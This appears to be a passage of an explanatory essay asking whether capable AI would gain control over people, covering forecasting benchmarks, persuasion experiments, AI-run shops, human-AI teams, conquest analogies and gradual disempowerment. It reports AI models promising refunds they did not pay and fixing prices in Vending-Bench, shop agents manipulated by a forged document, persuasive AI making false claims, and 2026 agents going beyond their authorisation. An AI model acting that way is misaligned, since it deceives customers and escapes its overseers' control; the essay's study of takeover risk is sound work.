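Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that superintelligent machines would have a culture of their own that evolves much faster than ours, because the machines could share what they learn without putting it into words. They count proofs, software tools, notes and records of reasoning as cultural products, because each saves later machines from repeating the work. AlphaZero improved in a similar way. Its basic design stayed the same, but each version learned from games that earlier versions had played. Machines could also change their designs quickly, whereas human genes changed little while culture transformed human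 life.

Under Henrich's formula, machines would have an advantage in keeping skills, because a copied file loses nothing. This makes a close to zero, so even a small group would never forget a skill. But gains depend on b, the variation between learners, and machines might have no advantage there because identical copies may all try much the same things. Gains also grow slowly with the number of learners, so a million times as many would add only about 14b per generation. More generations per year would make a larger difference if the machines could tell which of their new ideas were good.

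Models also start from human culture instead of building their own. That gives them an advantage over Franklin's crew, since a model can read descriptions of Inuit hunting before it needs them. However, Franklin's men also had a library, and it didn't teach the survival skills they needed. Amundsen learned those skills by living with the Inuit. A model trained on text may have the same difficulty with knowledge that nobody has written down.

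People can learn from machines, as the Polar Inuit learned from their visitors. If they keep doing so, machine culture adds to human culture, which supports Barak and Edelman's view. If they only use the machines' results, they may become like the Polar Inuit during their 40 years without kayaks, aware that earlier generations could do something they no longer can.

### How people's position differs from gorillas'

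The comparison with gorillas fails in several ways, most of which favour people:

- Gorillas didn't build humans. People build AI systems, and can test them, copy them and go back to an earlier version.
- Gorillas had no say in what humans want. Developers choose how to train their models, and Russell proposes designing machines that are uncertain about their true objective, which he expects to make them more deferential. But choosing the training doesn't guarantee the intended goals.
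- Gorillas don't own anything that humans need in order to act. People own the data centres, power stations and bank accounts on which AI depends.
- Gorillas can't discuss humans or make plans about them. People can study AI, pass laws, and use other machines to watch for trouble.
- Humans evolved to survive and compete for food and territory. Machines don't have that history, though their training may give them goals that lead to similar behavior.

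Other differences are less comforting. Human ancestors took millions of years to become dangerous to gorillas, while AI has gone from writing clumsy sentences to proving new theorems in less than a decade. Models also learn from a huge record of how people think and what persuades them, whereas early humans had to learn about other animals by watching them. Gorillas never benefited from giving humans more power, but companies and governments can benefit greatly, at least at first, from giving more power to machines.

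## How ability turns into control, and when it does not

An AI more capable than people might gain control over them by planning further ahead, persuading them, or running companies better than they can. People might also hand it one decision after another. Researchers have begun to test the skills involved, mostly with low stakes and over short periods.

### Forecasting and planning

To plan well, an agent has to predict what will happen. In forecasting contests, entrants estimate the probability of events such as an election result or a rise in the oil price, and their answers are scored once the outcome is known. Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots. A score of zero in this comparison means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

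| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' latest lead over the bots is far too small to rule out chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the previous contest.

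In September 2026 a bot also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Liang's bot beat bots from four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. If one person can build a leading forecaster with so little time and money, good forecasts alone are unlikely to give any one AI or company power over everyone else for long.

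ForecastBench, another test, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. In October 2025 the best language model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, according to Metaculus's research synthesis *AI forecasting in 2026*. The test's organisers announced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI and the superforecasters were probably equal by July 2026.

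But the superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, and the organisers extrapolate from them to judge today's AI. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with people's performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also says the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

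About half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and entrants can see the current price or crowd forecast. In a pseudonymous post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that no entrant, human or AI, has reliably beaten the price it saw. If that is right, a tie on these questions is weak evidence of judgement, because a forecaster can do well by copying the price.

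Nobody yet knows whether AI forecasters do worse against people on longer-range questions. Metaculus Cup questions extend only about four months ahead. The ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly short-range and on topics with plenty of data, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, thinks people still have an edge over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

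Such a check is hard to speed up. A five-year forecast from 2026 can't be scored until 2031, when nobody will be using the model that made it. Testers can instead ask a new model about old events, but it may have read about the outcome in training or may find it in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites research showing that models can't forecast properly when told to ignore what they already know.

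Studies of people give mixed support to Barak and Edelman's argument that skill matters less further ahead. In 2015 Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days away. This eight-month gain is far more than the weather comparison would suggest. But Philip Tetlock, who worked on the same research, has written that experts' accuracy falls towards chance about five years out. Skill may therefore help a great deal with decisions about the next year, but very little with a plan for 2040.

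A planner also has to know what will happen *if* it does something. Suppose a hospital hires extra nurses whenever it expects a bad winter. Extra hiring then predicts more deaths, although the nurses save lives, and a planner who mistook this correlation for an effect would stop hiring. The Forecasting Research Institute tested "if" questions in about 2025 and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts there expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on "if" questions.

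Good forecasts can make money fairly directly. Theo Summer, a co-founder of the forecasting start-up Preseen, used AI to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. His was one of the best returns in the site's history, so luck probably helped. Summer, not the model, chose to bet and owns the money. Mantic sells forecasts to customers including a large American company and the British government, and those customers also decide how to use them.

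### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman doubted that AI could gain much by manipulating people. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little superior intelligence helps.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this on adults in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a proposal about UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with someone who argued for it, and rated it again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. They compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

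The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The best in most groups could win £1,000, and the debaters helped choose the topics.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
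| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect higher than the AI's average.

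The AI won mainly because it wrote so much. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Groups that made more claims persuaded more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

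So the advantage is more in bandwidth than in cleverness. It might shrink in a face-to-face meeting, where an AI would have to speak slowly enough for people to follow, but these experiments did not test speech.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The professionals came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Talking to one of them increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a non-political chat, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

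Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again, usually ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable four and a half months later.

Barak and Edelman were wrong if they meant that greater ability makes almost no difference when persuading adults. Their doubt is more reasonable when the person being persuaded has something to lose. Getting participants to change an opinion with nothing to lose, or to give away part of a pound, is much easier than getting a minister to give up her powers. But even a two-point effect could decide a close election if a campaign reached enough voters shortly before the vote.

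An AI adviser that talked to the same minister every day would also have far more opportunities to influence her than a stranger with 14 minutes. She might come to trust it for good reasons, such as a long record of useful advice. The experiments didn't test whether influence grows over repeated conversations.

An AI that can persuade people does not necessarily gain power itself. Hackenburg and colleagues expect AI persuasion to benefit campaigns and companies that can afford the best systems, and perhaps most of all the companies that build them, which can decide what positions their models will argue for. But if persuasion becomes cheap, small charities could gain too.

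### Running a business

Vending-Bench, introduced in early 2025 by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, simulates a vending-machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays a small daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it ended with $844.

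The average doesn't show that some runs were disastrous. Margondai and colleagues report that every model sometimes got into a state from which it never recovered, and that this didn't clearly depend on how much text the model could hold in memory. In one run, a model treated its business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

Newer models have done much better. Andon Labs released a harder version in late 2025, with a full simulated year and suppliers that sometimes cheat. Gemini 3 Pro ended its year with about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Both were far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thought a good strategy could earn, though stronger models have come out since. Opus 4.6 made some of its money by promising refunds that it didn't pay and by agreeing prices with competitors. Its instructions were to do whatever it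 took to maximise its balance.

In spring 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model called Claudius run a small, real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, choosing stock and prices and dealing with customers by chat. Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. It also ignored an offer of $100 for drinks worth about $15.

In the next round, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools and stricter procedures, and the business mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss to keep it disciplined, but the boss approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them. When The Wall Street Journal hosted a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters got it to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation. They used a forged document to convince the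 agents that the board had suspended the boss. The shop finished more than $1,000 in debt.

The same kind of AI system can be very persuasive and very easy to persuade. Its gullibility limits how much power it could hold in a business, because rivals and customers would look for ways to exploit it. Developers can probably train models to be less gullible, so the limit may not last.

A shop also gets feedback within days, so these experiments are too short to test an AI chief executive that plans a decade ahead. Claudius couldn't own the shop, sign a lease or stop Anthropic from closing it, and a competent AI manager would have the same limits. An AI might get round the law by working through a person, but that person would have some power over it too.

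### People with AI against AI alone

Barak and Edelman argue that AI with long-term goals would have to compete with people who have AI tools of their own. Chess is the longest test of such partnerships. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, played Veselin Topalov a month after beating him 4–0 without computers. This time both could consult a computer, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage, and they drew 3–3.

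In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online chess tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers. They used three ordinary computers and were very good at deciding which program to trust in which position. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with a computer could matter more than a strong player or a powerful machine.

Those skills became much less valuable as chess programs improved. Correspondence players, who have days for each move, are still allowed to use programs, and nearly all top games now end in draws. A player who accepts every suggestion will do as well as the program, and on most moves disagreeing would only make her do worse. So a person can keep pace with a machine by letting it make the decisions, but she then has little control over the game.

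The same thing can happen outside chess. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a doctor 70%. If she overrules it in a randomly chosen fraction r of cases, the team is right in a share

(1 − r) × 0.9 + r × 0.7

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a person is right in 70%. If she overrules it in a random fifth of cases, the team is right 86% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. If she instead overrules it only in the tenth of cases where it is right just 40% of the time, and she is still right in 70% of those, the team reaches 93%. The partnership's success therefore depends on whether the person can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong.

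Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The teams did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. In one experiment, people recognised birds in 81% of pictures, the AI in 73%, and the two together in 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

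These experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and most used simple systems that sort things into categories. The results varied so much that Margondai and colleagues warn against applying the average to current AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the task was to create something, such as a text or a picture, which is closer to how people use language models. But AI is now the stronger partner in more jobs, and teams in the older experiments tended to lose when the AI was stronger.

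Forecasting provides newer evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Professional forecasters use language models too, so the Metaculus contests set people with AI tools against AI alone, which is close to Barak and Edelman's comparison. In mid-2025 the people had a large lead, and a year later they had almost none. That supports the claim that people with AI can keep pace for now, but the trend gives little reason to expect them to stay ahead.

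The comparison also leaves out time and cost. A forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost over $10,000, while one from the start-up FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars, according to Hindustan Times. A company that waits for the human team might get an equally good answer after its rival has acted.

### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the AI 2027 scenario, argued in a 2020 essay that a small group can take over a large society without being far superior to it. His example was the Spanish conquests, which Yudkowsky and Soares also use. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and conquered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. Kokotajlo thinks modest advantages in weapons, ships and experience of conquest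 were enough. An AI might likewise need a lead in only a few important skills.

Cortés took power partly by capturing the Aztec ruler Moctezuma, and Pizarro did the same with the Inca ruler Atahualpa. Both rulers kept giving orders as prisoners, and for a time many of their subjects obeyed. Atahualpa had a room filled with gold in the hope of going free, but Pizarro had him killed anyway. A small group could never have run either empire directly, but it could use the existing chain of command.

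But local allies were essential. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed several hundred of his men. When he came back to besiege the city, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards, but tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other peoples who hated Aztec rule fought with him. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were ending a civil war, and several peoples they had conquered joined him.

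Disease also helped the conquerors. Smallpox killed many Aztecs shortly before the siege, including Moctezuma's successor, and an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor whose death started the civil war. Kokotajlo responds with a third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, who took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1507 and 1515. The local people in that region were no more vulnerable to disease than the Portuguese. But Afonso captured ports and shipping routes and left most of the nearby land to its rulers.

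The examples are also all successes, and anyone who looks only at famous conquerors will overestimate how often a small, well-armed group wins. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and similar weapons, and only four survived to reach Mexico.

Given these objections, the conquests are poor evidence that better technology alone lets a few people defeat millions, but better evidence that a newcomer can gain power over a divided society by offering each side help against the other. An AI could do something similar if rival companies or countries each gave it authority in order to beat the others. The Tlaxcalans had little idea what Spain would do after the war, but people today can at least discuss the danger before giving an AI such authority.

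### Losing control without a contest

In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. They say economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers who lose the support of all these groups usually fall. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, institutions could ignore people's wishes with fewer consequences.

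Control could pass to an AI through a series of sensible decisions. A city might first let an AI schedule its buses, then plan its budget, then draft its laws, because the results were better each time. Officials who checked every step would make the city slower than its neighbours. After 20 years the council might still vote on every proposal but no longer understand them well enough to reject any.

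Changes in one part of society could also speed up changes in another. Companies run mostly by AI could earn more and lobby for laws that suited them. A government that raised most of its revenue from those companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Something like this happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue, where rulers rely less on their citizens' taxes and often give them less say.

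One reply is that people with faithful AI assistants would notice what was happening and use them to help stop it. An assistant could read a thousand-page budget and tell a voter which parts harmed her. But noticing a problem isn't always enough when competitors keep using AI. A shop owner's faithful assistant might advise her to rely on AI too, because she would go bankrupt if she were the only one to refuse. She would need an agreement or law that also bound her competitors.

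Critics also point out that people could stay in control as owners. Shareholders appoint a company's directors without working there, and pensioners vote without having jobs, so there is good reason to doubt that losing work must mean losing power. However, ownership is only as secure as the courts and police that enforce it, and many people own very little. The idea works best in a democracy where AI's profits are widely shared, and better AI would not bring that about without political effort.

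To take a decision back from an AI, people must also still be able to make it themselves. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced doctors who search the bowel for growths that can become cancer. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of patients in whom they found a growth when working without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. AI may not have caused the drop, because the patients before and after differed in relevant ways and other measures of the doctors' work didn't clearly decline. Studies of calculators in schools give some reason for optimism, since they found that calculators improved pupils' skills on the whole. That finding may not apply to officials who use a capable AI, because they may have nothing left to decide, while pupils with calculators still have to decide what to calculate.

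For now, developers can stop their systems. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after AI agents went beyond what they were authorised to do, and OpenAI withheld a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its limits in tests. The companies made these decisions themselves, and the systems' abilities didn't prevent them.

Such a pause depends on people noticing the problem and being willing to accept the setback. A developer that stops for a month loses a month of progress relative to its rivals, and loses more if its own researchers rely on the system they switched off.
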